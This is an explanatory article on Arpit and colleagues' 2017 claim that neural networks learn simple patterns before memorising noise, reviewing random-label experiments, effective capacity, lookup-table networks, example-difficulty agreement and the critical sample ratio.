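# Simple patterns before noise: the 2017 claim of Arpit et al. about how neural networks learn, and its tests

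## Why networks that can fit random labels raised a question

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Engineers choose the form of the function, and a training procedure sets the weights using examples. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) concluded in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* that networks learn simple patterns, shared by many examples, before they memorise individual examples.

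Arpit et al. were responding to a recent experiment in which another group had trained image-recognition networks on random labels. The networks fitted those labels almost perfectly. A network that can do this could in principle also memorize correctly labeled data and learn nothing general.

### Training a classifier

Most of the early experiments used classifiers, which take an input, such as a photograph, and return one label from a fixed list. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, gives the example of telling cats from dogs. A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels amounts to 30,000 numbers, three for each pixel, and the classifier has to turn them into a 0 for "dog" or a 1 for "cat". Someone supplies pictures with the right answers, and training adjusts the weights to make the outputs match those answers, so nobody has to write a rule for telling the animals apart.

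The search needs a measure of error, the loss, which is large when the outputs are far from the given labels. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. If w stands for all the weights together and R(w) for the average loss over the training examples, each step is

w(next) = w − λ∇R(w)

The gradient ∇R(w) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so subtracting it moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The learning rate, λ, sets the size of the step. Computing the gradient over the whole training set before every step is slow, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a small batch of examples, using a new batch for each step. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch. With 50,000 examples and batches of 128, an epoch takes 391 steps, and training often runs for dozens or hundreds of epochs.

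A network could score highly on its training examples by storing every answer, so a high score there proves little. Researchers therefore hold back a test set from training and measure how often the network is correct on it. Predicting correctly on such unseen examples is called generalisation. Researchers use a third portion of the data, the validation set, to make decisions during development, such as which network to keep. If they used the test set for those decisions, their choices would be fitted to it, and it would no longer be a reliable check of generalisation.

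A network overfits when it does well on its training set and badly on new data. One common remedy is early stopping, which Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, describe as ending training when the validation loss levels out or starts to rise, even though the training loss may still be falling. The practice was old by 2017, and Arpit and colleagues took its success as a sign that SGD reaches simpler models first.

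This research often uses two collections of small images, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST consists of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels each, which Burges, Cortes and LeCun assembled from data of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It has 60,000 training images and usually 10,000 test images. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) reports that researchers now widely consider it too easy. CIFAR-10 is harder. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. They are divided equally into ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Random guessing gives the right class 10% of the time.

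### The random-label experiment

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave each CIFAR-10 training image a label drawn at random from the ten classes, so one frog might be labeled a truck and another a ship. Each image kept its new label throughout training, but no rule connected images to labels. The group trained five networks with the same settings it had used for the true labels. Three were convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, and two were simpler networks in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer.

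| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| The same without batch normalisation, a rescaling step | 1,649,402 | 82.00% | 100.0% | 10.12% |
| Small Alexnet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100.0% | 10.48% |
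| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Three of the five networks fitted the random labels perfectly, and the other two came within one percentage point. All five performed at chance on the test images, because the random labels had no relation to what the images showed.

With random labels, the loss took longer to start falling, but total training time grew only by a small constant factor. Zhang and colleagues had expected training to stall or slow down badly. Training also reached a perfect fit when random pixels replaced the images, and the loss began to fall sooner than with random labels, perhaps because random images differ from one another more than photographs of the same kind of object do. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories, a larger network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels without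 any adjustment of its settings for the task.

### The trouble for explanations by capacity

The textbook explanation of generalisation rests on capacity, which is roughly the flexibility of the set of functions that a training procedure can choose from. If the set is small compared with the number of examples, a function is unlikely to match all of them by luck, so one that does match them will probably do well on new examples too. The formal version is a bound, ε, on the difference between training error and error on new data, which holds with high probability for every function in the set at once. ε depends on the set and the number of examples, but not on whether the labels make sense.

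The experiment relies on that last property. Since the network and the training settings were the same in both runs, the same ε has to cover both. On random labels, the small Inception network had a gap of about 90 percentage points between training and test accuracy, so ε must be at least about 90 points. The actual gap on true labels was about 14 points, but the best guarantee such an ε can give is that the error on new images will not exceed about 90%, which is useless because guessing achieves the same.

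SGD can reach a large set of functions in these networks, as *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains. This matters because the number of weights would exaggerate a network's flexibility if SGD only ever reached a small part of what the network could express. If the set of reachable functions were small, training error and test error would have to stay close together even on random labels. Test error was bound to be high there, so training error would have been high too, but it was close to zero.

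Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with a single hidden layer and 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n examples of d numbers each. The construction projects the examples onto a line, which takes d weights, and places a bend in the network's output before each example along that line. Each bend takes two weights, one for its position and one for the change of slope. For the CIFAR-10 training set, with 3,072 numbers per image, the total is about 103,000 weights, a small fraction of what the networks in the table had.

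Regularisation, a family of techniques that discourage complicated solutions during training, did not explain why networks that could fit random labels also did well on new data. The small Inception network scored 89.05% on the true test set with two such techniques switched on and 85.75% with both off.

The mathematics is still correct, but the explanation based on it does not apply to these networks. As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, a guarantee that holds for any data requires a small set of functions, but a network can generalise well on particular data without such a guarantee. In many later accounts, networks generalise because training tends to find simple functions among all those that fit the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem links the simplicity of a single function to its success on new data, and in August 2026 they still regarded the puzzle as unsolved.

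### Memorisation and effective capacity

The random-label runs showed that the networks can memorize labels that have no pattern. They did not show whether the same networks memorize real data or learn patterns in it, since both lead to 100% training accuracy. Arpit and colleagues investigated this question.

Arpit et al. gave no formal definition of memorisation. Intuitively, a procedure that memorises makes no use of what examples have in common, so their content is irrelevant to it. Their model case was k-nearest neighbours, which stores the entire training set and labels a new input using the k stored examples closest to it. For the experiments, they used a working definition of memorisation as "the behavior exhibited by DNNs [deep neural networks] trained on noise". A network trained on noise can only memorise, so if training on real data looks different, the network is not merely memorising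 the real data.

The definition covers whatever networks do with noise, which is less like using a lookup table than the intuition suggests. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained 20 convolutional networks from different random starting weights on the same random labelling of CIFAR-10. The networks gave nearly identical answers on the training images, but their answers on the test images diverged with increasing confidence. If each network had been returning the label of the closest training image, and all had used the same measure of closeness, their answers would have matched on the test images too.

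Attri and Guth also found that networks did not store the examples independently. According to their fitted curve, a network needed roughly 59 epochs to reach 95% accuracy on 3,125 randomly labelled images, but only about 36 epochs on 50,000. Arpit and colleagues reported the opposite trend for noise in their networks, so the effect of dataset size probably depends on the set-up.

For capacity, by contrast, the 2017 paper does have a formal definition. A learning algorithm A, in its sense, is a network together with a complete training recipe, for example a particular architecture trained for 100 epochs by SGD with a learning rate of 0.01. A(D) is the set of functions, or hypotheses, that this algorithm can produce from a dataset D. It is a set because the starting weights and the order of the batches are random. The effective capacity of the algorithm is then

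EC(A) = { h | there is a dataset D such that h ∈ A(D) }

or, in words, every function that the algorithm could reach on some dataset or other. The random-label experiment shows that this set is very large for ordinary image networks.

A toy example shows how little we can infer about any one dataset from an algorithm's effective capacity. Suppose the inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 6 and each is labelled A or B, so there are 64 possible functions. One algorithm, Lookup, stores the labels it has seen and guesses the rest at random. Another, Cut-off, checks whether the training labels fit the rule "A up to some point, B beyond it". If they do, it puts the point halfway between the highest A and the lowest B. Otherwise it behaves exactly like Lookup. Given all six numbers with any labels, both algorithms reproduce those labels, so each can reach all 64 functions and their effective capacities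 are identical.

Suppose the true rule is A for 1 to 3 and B for 4 to 6, and the training set holds only 1 and 2, labelled A, and 5 and 6, labelled B. Cut-off places its boundary at 3.5 and labels both missing numbers, 3 and 4, correctly. Lookup gets both right one time in four. If someone scrambles the four training labels to A, B, A, B, Cut-off memorises them, as Lookup does, so a test on random labels could never tell the two algorithms apart.

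Real networks have no explicit fallback rule like this, but the same reasoning applies to them. Arpit and colleagues concluded that any notion of effective capacity that leaves out the dataset is unlikely to explain why deep networks generalise.

### The claim and its three parts

The claim is cautious in the abstract of the 2017 paper, where the results "suggest" that deep networks "tend to prioritize learning simple patterns first". The list of findings is less cautious, stating that "DNNs learn simple patterns first, before memorizing", and adds that training takes advantage of patterns that several examples share. These sentences combine three questions, and evidence on one does not necessarily settle the others.

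One question is whether a network trained on a mix of right and wrong labels fits the right ones earlier. Researchers can answer this without defining simplicity, by counting how many labels of each kind the network has fit at different points in training.

Whether the learned function grows more complex during training is a separate question, and answering it requires a measure of complexity. Arpit and colleagues estimated how many data points lie close to a boundary between predicted classes. Other measures can lead to different conclusions because, as Sterkenburg and colleagues stress, how simple a function looks depends on the language used to describe it. The learned function could also grow more complex even if every training label were correct. Conversely, a network might fit correct labels first only because they are in the majority and agree with one another, however complicated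 the rule behind them.

The order might be caused by SGD, the architecture, the starting weights or the data. Arpit and colleagues wrote of deep networks that "it is unclear why they find generalizable solutions on real data". They thought that the layered way in which these networks represent their inputs probably plays an important role, but did not present this as an experimental result.

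## Training on real data compared with training on noise

Arpit and colleagues tested the claim that networks "do not just memorize real data" by comparing training on real data with training on two kinds of noise. The first, randX, replaces the images with random numbers that have the same mean and variance as the real pixels. The second, randY, keeps the images but replaces the true labels with random ones. Some experiments apply the noise to the whole training set, and others apply it to only a stated share.

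### Easy and hard examples

A procedure that simply stores its examples should handle them all equally well. If a network instead learns patterns that many examples share, the examples that best fit those patterns should be easier than the rest. Arpit and colleagues trained a fully connected network for one epoch 100 times, each time with new random starting weights and a new order of examples. They then calculated how often the network misclassified each of 1,000 examples. *Deep Nets Don't Learn via Memorization*, an early poster on the same work by Krueger, Ballas and colleagues, identifies the real images as CIFAR-10.

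On real data, misclassification rates varied widely from image to image. Across runs, the networks consistently classified many images correctly and many others incorrectly.

Some variation would appear even if all examples were equally hard. Suppose the network had a 20% chance of classifying each example correctly in each run. The number of correct runs out of 100 would follow a binomial distribution with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 4, so nearly all of the 1,000 examples would be classified correctly in 8 to 32 runs. Arpit and colleagues drew 1,000 points from a binomial distribution with the average chance of success on randX. The result closely resembled the randX curve, which suggests that all the noise images were equally difficult.

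The randY curve did not match a binomial one. Images with random labels still resemble one another, and a few similar images will sometimes receive the same label by chance. A network that responds to their shared features can then classify all of them correctly. The group thought that the first-layer filters of a convolutional network trained on randY supported this explanation. The explanation also implies that the two kinds of noise are not equivalent. Networks still make some use of shared patterns when labels are random, which complicates defining memorisation as the behaviour of networks on noise.

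"Easy" in this experiment means only that a network usually classifies the example correctly after one epoch. Arpit and colleagues conjectured that simple patterns account for the easy examples, but they did not measure how simple any pattern was here.

### Loss-sensitivity

How much does a single training example matter for the rest of training? Arpit and colleagues could not measure directly how far a network had memorised an example, so they used a substitute. They calculated how much the loss at a later point would change if the content of an earlier example x had been slightly different:

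g(x, t) = ‖∂L(t)/∂x‖₁

Here L(t) is the average loss after t steps of SGD. The gradient has one entry for each pixel of x, and the bars with the subscript 1 stand for the sum of the entries' absolute values. The average of g(x, t) over all steps is the loss-sensitivity of x.

The influence of x on later losses is indirect, because it runs through the weights. A network with a single weight w is enough to show this. Let its prediction for an input x be wx and its loss ½(wx − y)², where y is the right answer. One step of gradient descent on this example changes the weight from w₀ to

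w₁ = w₀ − λ(w₀x − y)x

If u is another input and v its right answer, the loss on that example is now ½(w₁u − v)². By the chain rule, its derivative with respect to the earlier input x is

(w₁u − v)u × (−λ)(2w₀x − y)

The first factor is how the loss responds to the weight, and the second is how the weight responds to x. In a real training run, a change in x also alters every later step. The calculation therefore has to treat all the updates as one long formula and apply the chain rule backwards through it, a technique known as unrolling. This takes a lot of computation, and the experiment was small, with 1,000 MNIST digits shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels and a network with two layers of 16 units.

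The group summarised the results with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 when all values are equal and approaches 1 when one value in a large set makes up the whole total. For example, five sensitivities of 1 give a coefficient of 0, while sensitivities of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5 give 0.8.

The coefficient was high on real digits because only a minority of them had a high loss-sensitivity, whereas nearly all the random inputs did. This would be expected if most real digits repeat information that other digits also supply, so that altering one has little effect, since noise has no such redundancy.

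The group then gave each of the 1,000 examples its own class, so the network had to tell every example from every other. The Gini coefficient was still higher for real digits than for noise, which suggests that it depends partly on the structure of the images, not only on whether the network is memorising labels. Arpit and colleagues concluded that on real data the network probably does not memorise, "or at least not in the same manner" as on random data.

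They also calculated how strongly the loss on one class responds to training examples of another. According to the paper, the response was strongest within a class but more spread out across classes for real data, perhaps because different digits share strokes. According to the caption on the poster by Krueger and colleagues, the sensitivity was more closely tied to class for real data. These two descriptions are hard to reconcile, so this part of the result is weak evidence.

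### Capacity and training time

Arpit and colleagues also tested how large a network must be, by varying the number of units in each layer of a two-layer network on MNIST. With real data alone, 4,096 units per layer were enough for nearly the best validation accuracy. When they mixed noise into the training set, the best validation accuracy required a wider network. Noise inputs had the same effect on CIFAR-10, but random labels on CIFAR-10 showed no relationship between capacity and validation accuracy.

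Traditional learning theory instead suggests that a smaller network is safer when part of the data is noise, because it has room only for the most regular patterns. The group's proposed explanation is that these networks fit the whole training set in any case, and that a wider one can fit the noise without disturbing what it learns from the real examples.

Arpit et al. measured training time as the number of epochs a network needed to reach 100% accuracy on its training set. In one series of experiments, they kept the training set at 50,000 examples and varied the network's width. In another, they kept the width at 4,096 units and varied the number of examples. The noise level was the share of examples whose inputs they had replaced with random numbers.

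Narrower networks and larger training sets slowed training on every kind of data, but more so on noise. On real data, widening the network soon stopped helping. The effect of dataset size fits the idea that networks extract patterns, because a new real example mostly repeats patterns found in the others, while a new noise example has to be memorized separately. Measuring training time in epochs understates the slowdown from larger datasets, since each epoch then takes more steps.

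In their poster, Krueger and colleagues contrast this sensitivity to capacity and dataset size with the small constant factor that Zhang and colleagues had reported. Attri and Guth may have found the opposite trend because their noise was random labels on real photographs, while this series used random inputs.

### Chatterjee's lookup tables

These differences are evidence against memorisation only if a system that merely memorised would behave the same way on real data and noise. Chatterjee (2018), in *Learning and Memorization*, tested that assumption by building a system that only memorises and checking whether noise was also harder for it to learn.

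The basic unit is a lookup table, which takes a few inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns 0 or 1. The table has one row for every combination of inputs. During training it counts how often each combination occurs with each answer, and afterwards it returns the more frequent answer. It breaks ties at random, including in rows with no training examples, where both counts are zero. Chatterjee illustrates this with seven training examples. The input 000 occurs once with the answer 0 and twice with the answer 1, 001 occurs once with 1, 100 once with 0, and 110 once with each answer.

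| Input | Times with answer 0 | Times with answer 1 | Answer after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 001 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 010 | 0 | 0 | random |
| 011 | 0 | 0 | random |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 101 | 0 | 0 | random |
| 110 | 1 | 1 | random |
| 111 | 0 | 0 | random |

The table gets five of the seven examples right, and no function of these three inputs could do better, because some identical inputs have different answers. It is less useful for new inputs, because half of its rows are empty. A single table is impractical for images. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so even if each pixel were only black or white, the table would need 2⁷⁸⁴ rows, and 60,000 training images would leave almost all of them empty.

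Chatterjee therefore arranged many small tables in layers. Each table in the first layer takes a few randomly chosen pixels as input, and each later table takes the outputs of a few randomly chosen tables in the previous layer. Training goes through the layers in order. In every layer, each table counts how often each combination of its inputs occurs with each final answer. Training uses no gradient or search, and the connections never change.

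Small tables fill up faster than large ones. The example above could instead use two tables with two inputs each, one for the first and second digits and the other for the first and third. Each would have only one empty row out of four. An input such as 011, whose row in the large table is empty, would then have a filled row in one of the two small tables.

The main task was to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. The network had five hidden layers of 1,024 tables and a single table at the end. With eight inputs per table, it reached an accuracy of 0.89 on the training images and 0.87 on the test images. Depth helped a great deal, as the average table's training accuracy rose with each layer, from 0.61 in the first to 0.88 in the fifth.

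Chatterjee then shuffled the training labels and repeated the experiment with tables of different sizes.

| Inputs per table | Training accuracy, real labels | Test accuracy, real labels | Training accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| 6 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| 12 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
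| 14 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.98 |

Random labels are harder for this network too. It needs 12 inputs per table to reach an accuracy of 0.82 on random labels, but only 4 to reach 0.81 on real ones. The 12-input version also reproduces the puzzle that Zhang and colleagues found in neural networks, since it can fit most of the random labels yet reaches a test accuracy of 0.90 when trained on real ones.

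Chatterjee concluded that "such differences can appear even with brute force memorization". If so, a difference between results on real data and on noise would not rule out that neural networks memorise both. The lookup network counts in the same way whatever the labels are, and it has no separate fallback for noise, unlike the toy algorithm Cut-off, so the difference in its results comes entirely from the data.

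One possible reply is that the lookup network does not really memorise by brute force. A small table pools all the examples that agree on its few inputs, so the network uses what examples have in common, which the 2017 paper's intuitive notion of memorisation excludes. This reply keeps the claim's wording but weakens its meaning. If counting qualifies as learning patterns, then "do not just memorize" describes little about gradient descent on real data that isn't also true of a collection of small tables.

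The objection applies directly to the experiments on capacity, where the size of the tables corresponds to the width of the network. It applies less directly to training time, because a lookup network has no epochs and Chatterjee did not vary the number of examples. The study also did not measure easy examples or loss-sensitivity. The same digits might well be easy for lookup networks with different random connections, since a typical digit will tend to match rows with many entries, but this is a guess.

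The tables were also less accurate than convolutional networks. On the same digits, a convolutional network reached a test accuracy of 0.98. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10 with one bit per colour channel, the tables reached 0.63 and a convolutional network 0.71. Chatterjee advised caution in comparing the two systems because gradient descent can find useful intermediate targets for hidden layers, whereas every table has the final answer as its target. Chatterjee later developed an explanation of gradient descent called coherent gradients, which is one of the theories of why networks at first classify mislabelled examples correctly.

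Another way around the problem is to look for memorisation in networks trained only on real labels. In *Detecting Learning vs Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Chaibub Neto (2018) trained small networks to tell pullovers from coats in Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, and extracted the 16 numbers that each network computed for an image in its last hidden layer. Chaibub Neto then trained a simpler classifier to predict shuffled labels from those numbers, and tested it on copies of the training images with 5% or 10% of the pixels shuffled. Since the shuffled labels have nothing to do with clothing, the classifier could beat guessing only if the 16 numbers preserved details of individual images. Chaibub Neto counted any accuracy above guessing as memorisation, and any further gain from using the true labels as learning.

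By this test the networks both learned and memorised. Networks trained on random pixels also showed some learning, which is surprising because any link between random pixels and labels is accidental. The method does not measure the absolute amount of memorisation, and Chaibub Neto recommended it only for comparing networks. Still, the result is another reason to doubt that networks trained on noise only memorise.

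### Whether different networks find the same examples easy

The easy-examples experiment covered a single epoch and one kind of network. Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, followed whole training runs and compared architectures. For a group of N networks that have each trained for e epochs, they defined the agreement on an example as

(number of networks that classify it correctly after e epochs) / N

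If the networks learned independently, most examples would have an agreement close to the average accuracy. If they all learned the examples in the same order, every example would have an agreement of either 0 or 1.

When 27 ResNet-50 networks were trained on ImageNet, they learned the images in largely the same order. After a few epochs, most images had an agreement near 0 or near 1, and with further training, images moved from the lower group to the upper one. The same happened on test images, so the shared order extended to examples the networks had not trained on. It also appeared in a text task, in which networks assigned programming-language tags to Stack Overflow questions.

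To compare architectures, Hacohen and colleagues averaged each example's agreement over all epochs, so examples that networks learn early get high scores. The correlation of these scores was 0.99 between two separate groups of ResNet-50 networks, 0.97 between ResNet-50 and DenseNet, and 0.87 between ResNet-50 and AlexNet, although AlexNet is much weaker, with an error rate of 45% against ResNet-50's 24%. ResNet-50 first learned the images that AlexNet could also learn, then learned others.

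The shared order depends on the data as well as the networks. When the group shuffled the labels of a set of animal pictures, the networks still reached 100% training accuracy but no longer learned the pictures in a shared order. The shared order also disappeared on two artificial tasks that networks can learn, one using striped patches that differed in orientation and colour, and the other using points from two heavily overlapping clouds. The result for random labels differs somewhat from that of Arpit and colleagues, who found more structure in randY than chance would produce, but both groups found far less structure than in real data.

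The order in which neural networks learn examples does not come from the data alone either. AdaBoost, an older method that combines many simple classifiers, learned CIFAR-10 in a different order, with a correlation of only 0.35 to that of neural networks. Using features from a trained image network instead of raw pixels raised AdaBoost's accuracy considerably but lowered the correlation to 0.05. This matters for the dispute over memorisation because, if any learner that benefits from typical examples produced the same order, the order would not be evidence about neural networks in particular. Hacohen and colleagues did not explain why certain examples are easy, and they noted that the same image can be easy in one dataset and hard in another.

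Correlations as high as 0.99 describe averages over many networks, and single runs are much less consistent. In *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024) trained 40 small ResNets on CIFAR-10 and compared several difficulty scores, including the average loss during training and the epoch after which a network always gets the example right. They found that scores varied considerably between runs, generally more for harder examples. Even when scores were averaged over five runs, using five other runs changed the median example's rank by 3% to 10% of the dataset.

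Despite this variation, most of the scores measured much the same kind of difficulty, since a single combination of the averaged scores accounted for about 85% of the differences between examples. Difficulty also depended on architecture. Using most of the scores, Kwok and colleagues could tell without error whether a network was a ResNet or a VGG, another convolutional design, from its results on just eight well-chosen images. They concluded that only a minority of examples have a difficulty that does not depend on the model. Scores from two architectures can still correlate highly overall while differing consistently on particular images.

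Agreement is lower still in networks that start from earlier training. In *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, Daga and Ramu (2026) took networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained them further on retinal scans or on photographs of 200 bird species. For each image, they estimated how readily a network misclassifies it after first classifying it correctly. The rank correlations of these estimates were 0.37 to 0.59 between two runs of the same architecture, but only 0.19 and 0.30 between a convolutional network and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

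The epoch at which a network first classified an image correctly was somewhat more stable, with correlations of 0.41 to 0.72 within an architecture. This measure is also closer to what Hacohen and colleagues measured. An earlier version of the study reported almost no agreement between runs. Daga and Ramu traced this to an error in their analysis, which matched images by their position in the training set even though the runs used different subsets in different orders.

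*Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) reports that the internal representations of different vision models match most closely on images where the models' answers agree.

Recent work has extended the question to language models, which train by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, found that the loss on an individual token in its context tends to stay level, drop within a short stretch of training and level out again. The drop comes at similar times in runs with different random seeds. They also trained two models on an artificial task with ten levels of difficulty, one with all levels equally common and one with mostly easy examples. Among the 5,955 test examples that both models learned within the observed period, the orders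 in which the two models learned them had a correlation of 0.87. The orders agreed less for examples learned late. So artificial data can produce a shared order after all, at least when its designers build in large differences in difficulty.

Different language models also learn whole skills in a similar order. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested models with 410 million to 13 billion weights on 91 simple tasks, such as copying a word or forming a plural, at many points during training. They recorded when each model first reached 80% accuracy on each task. Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation between these orders ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, with a mean of 0.81, even though some of the models had trained on very different texts. The strength of the agreement depends on how learning a task is defined. It fell substantially when they instead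 recorded when a model reached a given fraction of its own best score, perhaps because a weak model can reach that mark early without being able to do the task.

The binomial comparison from 2017 remains relevant to such measurements, because chance can look like a difference between models. In reinforcement learning, where a language model practises on problems and is rewarded for correct answers, developers often select problems by how frequently the model solves them. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) labelled a mathematics problem as hard if a model solved it in at most 10% of attempts. With 32 attempts per problem, the lists of hard problems for separately trained copies of a model had an overlap of 0.751, where 1 would mean identical lists. Testing the same model twice gave an overlap of only 0.798, so about 81% of the apparent disagreement between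 the copies would have arisen without any difference in training. They projected that an overlap of 0.90 would take 242 attempts per problem, whereas 8 to 16 attempts gave between 0.63 and 0.73.

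## Training on a mixture of correct and random labels

Finding out what a single network learns first requires training data with both a pattern to learn and noise to memorise, so comparing a network trained on real data with another trained on noise is not enough. Zhang and colleagues had already trained networks on such mixtures by randomising a share of the CIFAR-10 labels. Whatever the share, the networks eventually fitted the whole training set, and their test error rose steadily towards 90% as the share grew. Zhang and colleagues measured those errors at the end of training. Arpit and colleagues' claim about simple patterns rests mainly on an experiment that followed networks trained on mixed labels from the start.

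### Accuracy during training

Arpit et al. replaced between 20% and 80% of the MNIST or CIFAR-10 training data with noise, using random inputs in some runs and random labels in others. They trained a fully connected network on MNIST and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, and recorded accuracy on the training set, including the noisy examples, and on validation images.

When some of the training labels were random, validation accuracy reached its maximum before training accuracy was high. It then fell as the network fitted the rest of the training labels. A larger share of random labels lowered both the maximum and the final validation accuracy.

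A label drawn at random from ten classes is correct a tenth of the time, so replacing 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the labels with random ones changes only 18%, 36%, 54% or 72% of them, as *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes. CIFAR-10, for example, has 5,000 training images of cats. At the 80% level, about 1,400 of them are still labelled "cat", and each of the nine wrong labels appears on about 400. A network that recognised every image would match only 28% of the training labels at this level. If a network fits the correct labels first, we should therefore expect high validation accuracy alongside low training accuracy.

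Test accuracy also rises and then falls in a larger network. In *mixup* (2017), whose training method is discussed below, an 18-layer ResNet was trained on CIFAR-10 with half the labels replaced by random ones. Its test error fell to 18.8% at its lowest but had risen to 44.6% after 200 epochs.

Arpit and colleagues reported this early peak in validation accuracy only for random labels, although random inputs also lowered that accuracy. A likely reason is that an image of random pixels is far from any photograph, so a network can memorise it without changing its answers on photographs. Memorising a photograph of a cat labelled "truck" is more likely to change its answers on photographs of similar cats.

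Validation accuracy is indirect evidence about the order of fitting, because it does not show what the network predicts for the mislabelled training images. Later studies checked the predictions for each of those images. For example, *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues, 2021) found that networks classified many mislabelled images as their true class before learning the wrong labels.

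None of this requires the function learned early in training to be simple, because the true label is still the most common in every class, even at 80% noise. Arpit and colleagues relied on a separate measure for the part of their claim about simplicity.

### The critical sample ratio

A classifier with k classes computes k scores, f₁(x) to f_k(x), for an input x and returns the class with the highest score. Its decision boundaries are the places in the space of possible inputs where the answer changes from one class to another. Arpit and colleagues reasoned that a more complex function divides this space into more regions, so more data points will lie close to a boundary. They called a data point x a critical sample if there is a point x̂ such that

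argmaxᵢ fᵢ(x) ≠ argmaxⱼ fⱼ(x̂) and ‖x − x̂‖∞ ≤ r

Here argmax means the class with the highest score, and ‖x − x̂‖∞ is the largest change in any single pixel. A data point x is critical if changing each pixel by at most r can change the network's predicted class. The critical sample ratio (CSR) is the number of critical samples divided by the number of data points, and it doesn't depend on the true labels.

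Suppose the inputs are single numbers and the data are ten points at 0.5, 1.5 and so on up to 9.5. One classifier answers A below 5 and B above. Another changes its answer at 2, 5 and 8. With a radius of 0.6, only 4.5 and 5.5 are critical for the classifier with one boundary, so its CSR is 0.2. For the other classifier, 1.5, 2.5, 7.5 and 8.5 are critical as well, and the CSR is 0.6. Other radii give different results:

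| Radius | CSR, boundary at 5 | CSR, boundaries at 2, 5 and 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 4.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A radius that is too small or too large hides the difference between the two functions.

In one dimension, it is enough to look left and right of each point. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and nobody can check every point in a box with that many dimensions. The group therefore used a search that they called Langevin adversarial sample search. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to change a classifier's answer. For each image x, the search works as follows:

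1. Start with a copy of the image, x̃ = x.
2. Calculate how one of the scores, f_k, responds to each pixel, and keep only the sign of each response: +1 if raising the pixel raises the score, −1 if it lowers it.
3. Change each pixel of x̃ by 0.25 times its sign plus 0.2 times a random number from a standard normal distribution.
4. If any pixel is now more than r from its original value, move it back to exactly r away.
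5. If the network's answer for x̃ differs from its answer for x, stop and count x as critical. Otherwise, return to step 2, up to a maximum number of rounds.

The published steps do not specify which class k is. Without the added noise, the search would resemble an older attack, the fast gradient sign method, which can get stuck at a point where the gradient is zero even though the network's answer changes nearby. The noise lets the search move away from such points.

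The group set r to 0.3 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255. That is less than one brightness step in an ordinary image file, which is too small to see. Since each round moves a pixel by about 0.25, most pixels reach the edge of the box within two rounds.

On validation images from CIFAR-10, CSR rose gradually and then levelled off, whether the network had trained on real data, random inputs or random labels. It was higher for both kinds of noise than for real data. Krueger and colleagues add in their poster that CSR rose very quickly for random inputs and later, to almost the same level, for random labels. In the mixtures, CSR was higher when there was more noise. With random labels, it rose greatly as the network moved from fitting real data to fitting noise.

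### How far the ratio measures complexity

CSR rose even when every label was correct, so a rise does not by itself indicate memorisation. The large rise during memorisation is also hard to avoid, because a network that has learned to recognise cats can only fit a cat labelled "truck" by putting a boundary between that image and the cats around it. The CSR curves also show that such boundaries come close to images outside the training set. This supports a modest version of the claim, in which the function that predicts best has fewer boundaries near the data than the function that has also fitted the noise.

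The ratio also depends on where the boundaries are. If the single boundary in the example moved from 5 to 4.6, the point at 5.5 would no longer be critical and CSR would drop from 0.2 to 0.1, although the function would be no simpler. Something similar happens in real training. Arpit and colleagues report in a footnote that CSR on the training images first rose and then fell. The loss they used keeps falling as the network becomes more confident, even after it has classified an image correctly, so training pushes boundaries away from the training images. The function would therefore seem to become simpler late in training if CSR were measured only on those images.

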